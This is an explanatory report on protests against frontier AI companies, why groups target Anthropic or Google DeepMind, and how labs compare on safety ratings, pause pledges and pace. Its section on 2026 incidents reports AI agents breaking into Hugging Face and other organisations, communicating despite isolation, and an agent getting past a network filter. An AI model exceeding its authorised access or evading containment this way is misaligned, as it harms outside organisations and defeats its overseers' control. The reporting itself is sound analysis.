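# Choosing which AI company to target with protest

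## Which AI companies have been protested, by whom and for what?

Since 2023, activists have demonstrated outside the offices of the companies that build the most capable AI, mostly in San Francisco and London. Many fear that a system more capable than people could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Others are concerned about copyright, jobs, or the water and electricity that data centres use. Their demands range from keeping a promise about safety testing to a worldwide halt in AI development. The protests are small, from one person to perhaps a thousand marchers, and groups of that size have to choose which company to target.

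The companies in question are *frontier developers*, the firms that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021. Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis runs from London, is the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, and Elon Musk's xAI also train such models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are *safety-branded developers*, meaning that they publicly present themselves as unusually careful about AI risk, whether or not their conduct matches. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all backed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and protesters often quote it back to them.

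### The groups

People worried about AI risk were slow to start protesting. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, they long preferred an "inside game" of taking jobs at AI labs, in government or at think tanks and arguing for caution there.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023. Its national and local chapters call for a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems. Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, leads the American branch, and Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, leads the British one. PauseAI acts within the law and often emphasizes this.

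Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both taken part in PauseAI, founded Stop AI in 2024 after a dispute over that rule. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) quotes Elmore as saying she had "kicked them out" because they wanted civil disobedience that would break the law. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level in all areas, and its members sit down in company doorways and accept arrest. The group rejects violence. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that Stop AI denounced a senior member in November 2025 after he had allegedly renounced nonviolence, and said that it had warned the authorities and the AI companies about him.

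Stop the AI Race, a San Francisco campaign organised by Michaël Trazzi, brings other groups together for marches. Trazzi is a former AI safety researcher who now makes films and interviews. In his notices for the 2026 marches, he gives the times and stops in advance and doesn't ask anyone to risk arrest. In Britain, Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. They want citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people, to make legally binding decisions about how AI develops. Pull the Plug calls itself non-violent, which leaves open whether its members may break the law.

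Other organisations do not picket. ControlAI lobbies legislators, and the Future of Life Institute publishes statements. The institute's March 2023 open letter inspired PauseAI's central demand.

### The record from June 2025

On 30 June 2025, PauseAI staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind in King's Cross, as Loubser reported in the local press (*Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*). The charge concerned Google's release of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a safety report that PauseAI said the company had to provide. PauseAI (2025) called the protest its biggest yet, and *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts attendance at about 60.

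Two months later, on 1 September, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind on 5 September. Denys Sheremet, who had dropped out of a master's degree in AI, travelled from Amsterdam and joined Trazzi on the third day, as Waite (2025) reported in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'*. Trazzi fainted and stopped after about a week on the advice of two doctors. Reichstadter lasted 30 days on water, vitamins and electrolytes. Neither company responded, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

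The marches began in 2026. On 28 February, PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together through King's Cross. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* estimates 300 people at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion assembly at the end. Reports also differ on the route. Transformer lists the offices as OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google, while Yeni Şafak puts Google before Meta.

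Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, announced three marches in San Francisco. He expected about 140 people on 21 March, and exchange4media's *'Stop the AI Race'* (2026) reported that nearly 200 came. He expected about 200 people from 13 groups on 11 July, and Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, saw "hundreds". Trazzi quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that half of the participants came from the AI safety side and half from groups such as those opposed to data centres. Trazzi announced the 17 September march two days ahead, and it was far smaller. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people, and Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* reported "dozens".

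Anthropic's stock market debut in November prompted the next burst of protests. By then the main complaint was recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Members of Stop AI sang outside the company's headquarters on 17 November, two days before the listing, according to KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026). The next day, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) condemned the company by name.

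On 19 November two groups rallied at the office. The Guardian counted about three dozen people there by 11:00 and another 30 or so outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*. Malen's *Photos* (2026) and International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* both reported more than 100 in San Francisco. The Guardian's figure may be lower because it was a morning count. Later that day Stop AI members blocked the entrance and police arrested about four of them.

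PauseAI marched in London the same week, from the BBC to Downing Street. Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026) was published at 12:15 a.m. Turkish time on 22 November, so the march was on Saturday the 21st. Its headline and that of Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026) both give the turnout as "hundreds". The Russian agency TASS reported about 1,000 marchers, according to Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*.

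The most recent protest is another hunger strike. Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates from outside Anthropic on 23 November (Davis, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, 2026). Pho found him there on his tenth day, 2 December (*From hunger strikes to human barricades*, 2026). He has published eight conditions and says he will stop if any one of them is met (TechSpot, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*, 2026). He told followers that having to fast for more than 40 days would be "bad press for Anthropic" (Tom's Hardware, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). Pull the Plug has called a march in central London for 5 December.

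| Date | Group | Companies, in order visited | Demand | Stated reason for the choice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | PauseAI | Google DeepMind | Keep the testing and transparency promises Google made at the 2024 Seoul summit | Google broke them with Gemini 2.5 Pro | PauseAI |
| From 1 September 2025 | Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI | Anthropic | Stop development, work for an international halt, and have Amodei justify the risk | Its chief executive admits the danger | The San Francisco Standard |
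| From 5 September 2025 | Michaël Trazzi, Denys Sheremet | Google DeepMind | Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt if all other major companies did | Support for Reichstadter; a request Hassabis might grant | Waite |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI, Pull the Plug | OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Google | Chief executives to back a pause in public; binding citizens' assemblies | Organisers singled out no company | Transformer, Yeni Şafak |
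| 21 March 2026 | Stop the AI Race | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Chief executives to say whether they would stop if every other major laboratory did | Anthropic had dropped a pause commitment from its safety policy | Trazzi |
| 11 July 2026 | Stop the AI Race and allies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Commit to stop if every other major company, and China, does | Chief executives had voiced expectations without committing | Trazzi |
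| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race | OpenAI, Anthropic, then City Hall | City to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause | Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked for government action and Washington had not answered | Trazzi |
| 19 November 2026 | Ban RSI, Stop AI | Anthropic | Ban recursive self-improvement; Stop AI's sit-in also sought a ban on AI | One of few firms that might achieve it by 2027; day of its listing | International Business Times UK, Malen |
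| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI | None: BBC to Downing Street | A pause and tighter regulation | Addressed to the government | Yeni Şafak |
| From 23 November 2026 | Elliot Callender | Anthropic, with OpenAI named as next | Stop recursive self-improvement, fund lobbying for a treaty, warn users | Anthropic's use of recursive self-improvement | Tom's Hardware |

### Do protesters favour the careful companies?

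Every single-company protest in the table was at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The marches that visited companies each went to two to four, always including OpenAI. The record since mid-2025 therefore suggests that single-company protests tend to target developers that brand themselves on safety. At least one protest in that period was an exception. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covers an October rally outside OpenAI alone, part of a nationwide protest calling on Congress to regulate AI.

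Through February 2025, safety protesters had picked OpenAI more often than any other company. PauseAI lists protests in May 2023 at Google DeepMind in London (19 to 22 May), OpenAI in San Francisco (20 May) and Microsoft in Brussels (23 May), then another at OpenAI in February 2024. Elsewhere, PauseAI calls the Microsoft protest its first public action, which conflicts with those dates. Stop AI's first target was OpenAI. In February 2025 its members sat down at the company's doors and demanded that it shut down, and police arrested three of them for trespassing, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

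Protesters have picketed Meta separately in London, but Waite's account of those pickets concerns copyright, specifically the alleged theft of intellectual property to train models. In the safety protests covered here, Meta was only a stop on the February march and xAI only a stop in March, so neither was the sole target.

The turn towards Anthropic and DeepMind is therefore recent, and a few people account for much of it. Reichstadter's strike inspired one by Trazzi, who went on to run the San Francisco marches. Convenience and timing also played a part. Sheremet joked that London was quicker to reach from Amsterdam than San Francisco, and the November rallies followed the date of a stock market listing. About a dozen events are too few to show a settled strategy, but the reasons in the table are real. Protesters at these two companies pointed to promises and admissions that the companies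 or their leaders had made.

### Four ways a protest can act on a company

A few dozen protesters can hope to influence an AI company through its staff, its reputation, its money, or the governments and public who are watching, but they cannot directly stop it from training a model.

Some protesters have appealed to employees, who can argue inside the company, refuse a project or leave. Reichstadter retold the story of Abraham bargaining for Sodom and hoped to find ten "people of integrity" at Anthropic. Trazzi addressed his opening statement (*Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*) to DeepMind's employees as well as its managers. Waite found that several researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices came over to talk, while many more looked at the ground. Trazzi later claimed in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* that DeepMind employees had supported him internally,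 which rests on his word. Marchers in September 2026 went further and asked staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to quit. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic that month over safety, spoke at the November rally. David Krueger of Evitable, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, said there that he doubted the protest would sway many of his former colleagues, some of whom he thought too accepting of the company's approach.

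A protest can damage a company's reputation among customers, recruits and journalists who never see the picket. Callender described this effect in the remark about bad press, and PauseAI's mock trial depended on it, since a charge of breaking promises hurts only a company that wants people to trust its promises. PauseAI followed the trial with an open letter making the same accusation, which 60 British lawmakers had signed by late August 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

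Money has so far been the least used of the four. Researchers who study campaigns against companies separate the *disruption cost*, what a company loses by enduring a protest, from the *concession cost*, what it loses by granting the demand. Blocking a doorway for a few hours costs Anthropic very little, but it might lose its place among the leading companies if it gave up recursive self-improvement. Campaigners can also press a *secondary target*, a supplier, investor or customer whose withdrawal would hurt the company, but no protest in the table made that its demand. Anthropic's listing, which raised about $81 billion by the Guardian's account, was an obvious occasion to press investors, but Coxon told reporters that it "literally doesn't matter" whether people invest. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, feared that public shareholders would instead press Anthropic to keep its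 competitive edge.

The last route runs through governments and the public. Here the *target*, the company whose conduct a protest tries to change, can differ from the *audience*, the people the protest hopes to reach. Africanews' *US* (2026) reports that the crowd outside Anthropic on 19 November called on the authorities to rein in AI development. The October rally at OpenAI made a similar appeal to Congress, and Callender, while fasting at Anthropic's door, asked Californians to ring Governor Gavin Newsom and request a legislative session on recursive self-improvement. The September march went to both target and audience, walking from the two companies to City Hall. PauseAI's November march in London left out the company stops.

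A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, used much the same distinction against Reichstadter, writing that a hunger strike can either coerce a company or win public attention. The commenter ruled out coercion and thought attention unlikely because Anthropic was not even the most famous company neglecting AI safety. Another commenter, who had reviewed research on large nonviolent protests and thought them probably effective, was very unsure that the finding applied to hunger strikes. The first commenter was right about coercion, as Anthropic and DeepMind did not respond, but the strikes did win coverage in Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge.

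## Which companies are cautious, and which are racing?

Caution and speed are separate measures, though both sides of the dispute over targets assume that AI companies can be ranked on a single scale from careful to reckless. A company's caution depends on whether it publishes safety policies, lets outsiders test its models, issues its reports on time, keeps its promises and stops work when something goes wrong. Its speed depends on how close its models are to the best available, how often it releases new ones and how much it spends. A company can do well on both, since money and skilled staff help with each.

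### What independent raters found

Having a safety policy no longer sets an AI company apart. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve developers that have one, including Meta and xAI. Raters therefore look at what the policies contain and what else each company does.

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they had expertise in, up to six each. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the areas, counting an A+ as 4.3 points and an F as 0. The winter scores below come from the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025).

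| Company | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Score, winter 2025 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | F |
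| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not rated | F |

Anthropic led five of the six areas, and OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and used more outside testers. The two companies scored much closer to each other than to xAI. Both got a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. This is the area that worries most of the protesters outside Anthropic, and the index gives them no reason to think Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI in this area.

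The index depends heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims, can rarely see how well they protect their models from theft, and may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture. Four of the nine companies did not return the survey, including xAI, which had answered it for every earlier edition. Mistral, a French company that lets users download and modify its models, told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

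The institute that grades the companies also campaigns. It has condemned Anthropic by name, and one of its seven graders, David Krueger, spoke at the November rally. The panel still ranked Anthropic first, though the campaigning might have been a reason to distrust a low grade for the company.

SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, has rated only the policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first again, with 34%, while the median was 18% and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted all the best practices of its peers would have scored 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development.

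These scores rate written policies, which a company can ignore. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. They only partly corroborate the Future of Life Institute's index, because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel did the grading.

Other ratings are less flattering to the developers that market themselves on safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much companies disclose about their models, ranked Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon together in the middle of its table. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reported that safeguards against dangerous misuse held up in models from Anthropic and OpenAI but could be broken cheaply in models from Google and xAI. The panel's grades give some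 support to Google DeepMind's reputation for care, but FAR.AI's test does not.

### What became of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter protections against misuse and theft once a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If those protections were not ready, Anthropic would pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

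This commitment always had an exception, though many readers took it as a promise of a *unilateral pause*, meaning that Anthropic would stop whatever its rivals did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, traces the exception through the policy's versions. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor racing towards catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards.

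Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay development, but only in two situations, both involving a model powerful enough to do two years' worth of recent AI progress in one:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
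- Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. Anthropic will then hold back until its own precautions are at least as good.

If three companies are about equally advanced and one has weak safeguards, Anthropic's policy doesn't commit it to any delay, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. Protesters who talk about a race usually have this case in mind. The policy also doesn't include the *conditional pause* that the San Francisco marchers have been requesting, which is a promise to stop if every other major developer verifiably stops.

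Anthropic softened the change slightly in April by adding that it might pause in other circumstances too. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the two promises don't cover. Outsiders would find it hard to show that Anthropic had broken that commitment.

Anthropic's main reason is that one developer cannot keep the world safe by itself. It argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness, and that some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible without government help. It kept the existing standard, which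 it had been able to meet at reasonable cost.

Critics' main complaint is about trust. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the rewrite, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself "to the mast". One commenter replied that it was more than an impression, because Anthropic employees had told him so more than a dozen times and urged him to hold the company to it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless.

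Williams and Freund at first viewed Anthropic's policy rewrite negatively but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because the consequences would have been so severe. They preferred an honest statement to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it thinks carrying on is justified. But they worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open.

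By July the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a replacement. It is harder to tell whether the others copied Anthropic, because competition would have pushed all four companies to weaken their pledges.

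### Break-ins and pauses in 2026

Events over the summer tested the companies' conduct more severely than any rating had. From 11 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages even though OpenAI believed it had isolated them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

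Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

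Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, said the company had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

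OpenAI paused work again in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) linked the decision to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

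A pause takes money and time, so it is better evidence of caution than a policy document. But these pauses followed failures, and a company whose agents had not broken into anything would have had less reason to pause. The pauses are also evidence against using pledges to predict conduct. Anthropic paused some training six months after dropping its general promise to pause, and OpenAI, which promotes itself less as a careful company, paused more.

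Neither company fell far behind as a result. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after its post about pausing (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*, 2026).

### Who is ahead

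Anthropic's models have been at or near the top in quality. On 7 September, Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines test results into a single score, ranked Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra joint first (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, was alone in first place by the end of the month.

Anthropic was both cautious and fast with its Mythos model. NDTV reported that in April the company gave it to only a handful of trusted organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. The Future of Life Institute called that ability unprecedented. Restricting the release was careful, but Anthropic had created the problem by building the model.

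Ranking the companies by spending gives a different order. Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026), though that total covers much more than DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating data centers, at about 946 megawatts. xAI therefore has a good claim to be racing hard on construction. It also has the worst safety grade of the American companies, but its models did not lead the September rankings. Which company a protester should picket as "the one racing hardest" depends on whether that means the best model, the fastest releases or the largest investment.

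### Is a careful company at the frontier better than none?

Anthropic defends its position by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for some of the people building it to be careful. A company with a leading model can do safety research on it, show competitors which safeguards are practical, and speak to governments with authority. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its first one within months, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish such frameworks. FAR.AI notes that the strongest safeguards it tested give other developers a proven path to follow.

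The Future of Life Institute reports that the company also forfeited a Pentagon contract by refusing a demand for unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

Critics answer that Anthropic's safety image hides how much the company resembles its competitors. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, contrasted its first place in the index with reports that the US military had used its technology in a strike on a girls' school in Iran, which killed about 120 children. Amodei said that he did not know how the military had used the system, and that such a use would not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Krishan saw this as a reason to worry about the whole industry, since Anthropic had the best grade. Critics object to safety branding because "safest" sounds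 like "safe", when the best overall grade is a C+.

A deeper objection is that a careful competitor may speed up everyone else. Whether its entry lowers the total risk depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the careful company, whichever developer first builds extremely powerful AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The careful company then enters, with a 30% chance of building it first and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If its rivals behave as before, the total risk falls to 17% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20%). But if the extra competition makes them take less care, and their risk rises to 25%, the total becomes 20.5%, slightly worse than if the careful company had never entered.

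The careful company's presence becomes harmful if it intensifies the race enough to push its rivals' risk above the break-even point of just over 24%. If the company's own risk is really 15%, the break-even point drops to about 22%. The ratings give some evidence of how careful the company is, though their lowest grades are for controlling the most powerful systems, where a difference in care would matter most. They don't measure how much the company hurries its competitors, which is the main point of disagreement between defenders and critics.

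### The companies on both measures

Anthropic and OpenAI have the two best safety grades and the two models that shared first place in early September. A company can therefore be both "the careful one" and "the one racing hardest", and Anthropic currently has a strong claim to both descriptions. The table gives the evidence for and against each of the five American developers.

| Company | Index grade | Evidence of caution | Evidence against | Speed |
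|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Restricted Mythos; paused riskier training environments; lost a Pentagon contract over its limits | Dropped its general pledge to pause; models breached outside organisations | First in model quality in late September |
| OpenAI | C | Broadest risk testing; paused training twice; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Weakened its pause pledge; agents broke into Hugging Face | Tied for first in early September |
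| Google DeepMind | C | Expanded its safety framework to cover manipulation and internal use | Weakened its pause pledge; released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report; safeguards gave way in FAR.AI's test | Parent company plans about $200 billion of capital spending in 2026 |
| Meta | D+ | Published a fuller safety framework | Weakened its pause pledge; F for existential safety | Invests heavily, but did not lead the September rankings |
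| xAI | F | Has published a safety framework | Panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team; safeguards gave way in FAR.AI's test | Largest operating AI data centre; did not lead the September rankings |

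## Does protest move a company more when its staff share the worry?

Activists who protest outside an AI company that markets itself as safety-focused often hope to influence its employees. Such a company tends to attract researchers who fear what AI could do, and they can push for a change of course in internal meetings. If that works, one protester outside Anthropic could achieve more than a crowd outside a company whose staff don't share the worry.

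### The case for fasting outside Anthropic

Guido Reichstadter's statement, which appeared on the LessWrong forum in September 2025, addressed Anthropic's "management, directors and employees" but did not explain why he had chosen Anthropic over its rivals. Michaël Trazzi explained the choice in a comment a few hours before he began his own fast at Google DeepMind. He agreed that Anthropic was more safety-conscious and that protesting at the most reckless company seemed, at first glance, to make more sense, but he gave five reasons for choosing Anthropic anyway.

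Two of the reasons were practical. Stop AI had already blockaded OpenAI, and Trazzi expected OpenAI to remove a hunger striker sooner than Anthropic would. Wilkins reports in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike* that Reichstadter was still facing legal trouble for barricading OpenAI's doors. Trazzi also thought Anthropic's leaders were much more likely than OpenAI's to agree to a meeting.

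The other three concerned influence. Many Anthropic employees cared about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would start arguments inside the building, and there would be more if security threw him out. Dario Amodei had said on a podcast that he had done more than any other head of an AI lab to speak publicly about the risks, so moving against the strike would make him look inconsistent. And a strike at one company might lead to strikes at others.

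Trazzi was wrong about the meeting. Reichstadter told Wilkins that he wanted Anthropic to stop work or Amodei to explain himself "to my face", and after 30 days he had got neither. A strike did follow at DeepMind, but Trazzi started it himself, so it is weak evidence of whether the idea would spread without him, and Denys Sheremet's decision to join him is better evidence.

Another LessWrong commenter thought a single reply would be enough, because the chief executives who stayed silent would look like villains. A sceptic answered that a reply from Demis Hassabis would put pressure on Amodei only if a journalist asked Amodei about it. Since neither man responded, the strikes did not test the idea.

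### How pressure from staff would work

For a protest to work through employees, they must notice and discuss it, and some must then raise the issue with managers. Some must also be ready to quit or speak publicly, and managers must decide that losing those people would be worse than giving way.

Getting staff to talk to each other about the danger is the easiest part, but the protest has to add something, since the staff of an AI company already know the arguments. Trazzi reported sympathetic conversations with two DeepMind employees and a vaguely sympathetic one with David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. A critic on LessWrong doubted that this had changed anyone's mind. The critic wrote that some people worked at DeepMind even though they thought catastrophe more likely than did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for predicting that AI will kill everyone.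 The critic allowed that a strike might prompt such people to raise the subject with colleagues, which is all this step requires.

It takes some courage for employees to raise a worry with managers. Forrest Briscoe and Abhinav Gupta, who study activism inside companies, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that members of early employee groups feared managers would fire them or hold back their careers. *Why Do Some Social Movements Succeed While Others Fail?*, published by E-International Relations, cites the same two researchers on how employees know a company far better than outsiders do but also depend on it. Staff should find it easier to challenge an AI developer that promotes itself as safety-focused, because managers who publicly share a worry would look foolish punishing staff for expressing it.

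Staff who share the protesters' worry can find it hard to speak publicly. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies, according to The Hill. A threat to quit also has to be believable. A researcher who thinks Anthropic is the most careful developer has no better place to build AI, so they would have to threaten to leave the field or work on safety elsewhere.

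The last step is to calculate what each company could lose, shown here with invented numbers. Suppose two companies each employ 2,000 researchers, and losing one researcher costs $20 million in delayed work. At the careful company 40% of the researchers share the protesters' worry, and at the other 5% do. If a protest leads 2% of the worried researchers to credibly threaten to quit, the careful company could lose 16 people, or $320 million, and the other could lose two, or $40 million.

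If the protesters want a safety report published before each launch, and the delay would cost $100 million, the careful company should agree and the other should refuse. If they want the companies to stop training more powerful models, at a cost of $10 billion, both should refuse. For the careful company to agree, 500 researchers would have to threaten to leave, which is more than 60% of its worried staff. The other company has only 100 worried researchers, so it should refuse even if all of them threatened to leave.

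Staff pressure of this kind can therefore win modest concessions from a careful company, but is unlikely to win a halt. The calculation also depends on the 2% whom the protest itself moves. If those 16 researchers would have threatened to quit anyway, the protest has achieved nothing, however worried the workforce is.

### Who moved Anthropic on SB 1047?

Trazzi's example of staff pressure was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have held the developers of very expensive AI models responsible if they failed to take safety measures. He believed Anthropic's two main sources of pressure were its safety-conscious employees and Amazon, one of its largest investors.

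OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, xAI supported it, and Anthropic "dithered on an earlier version" and then came out in support, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

People disagree about whether employees swayed Anthropic. A critic on a related forum claimed that the company had lobbied to weaken the bill, had tried to kill it, and had behaved better than its rivals only because of internal pressure. Another commenter called the claim about weakening the bill complicated and the other two false, arguing that Anthropic had wanted a weaker bill that could survive. Legislators had also amended the bill partly to win Anthropic over, so the company had a reason to support the final version whatever its staff thought.

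Other companies' behaviour makes staff pressure look less decisive. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported that more than 100 AI workers publicly backed the bill in defiance of their employers. The companies that opposed it still did not change sides. xAI supported the bill despite having no reputation for worried staff, which suggests that the views of the person in charge can matter more. No picket plays a part in Anthropic's decision in any of these accounts, so at most they show that employees can influence the company, and whether protesters can influence employees remains untested.

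### The letter of July 2026

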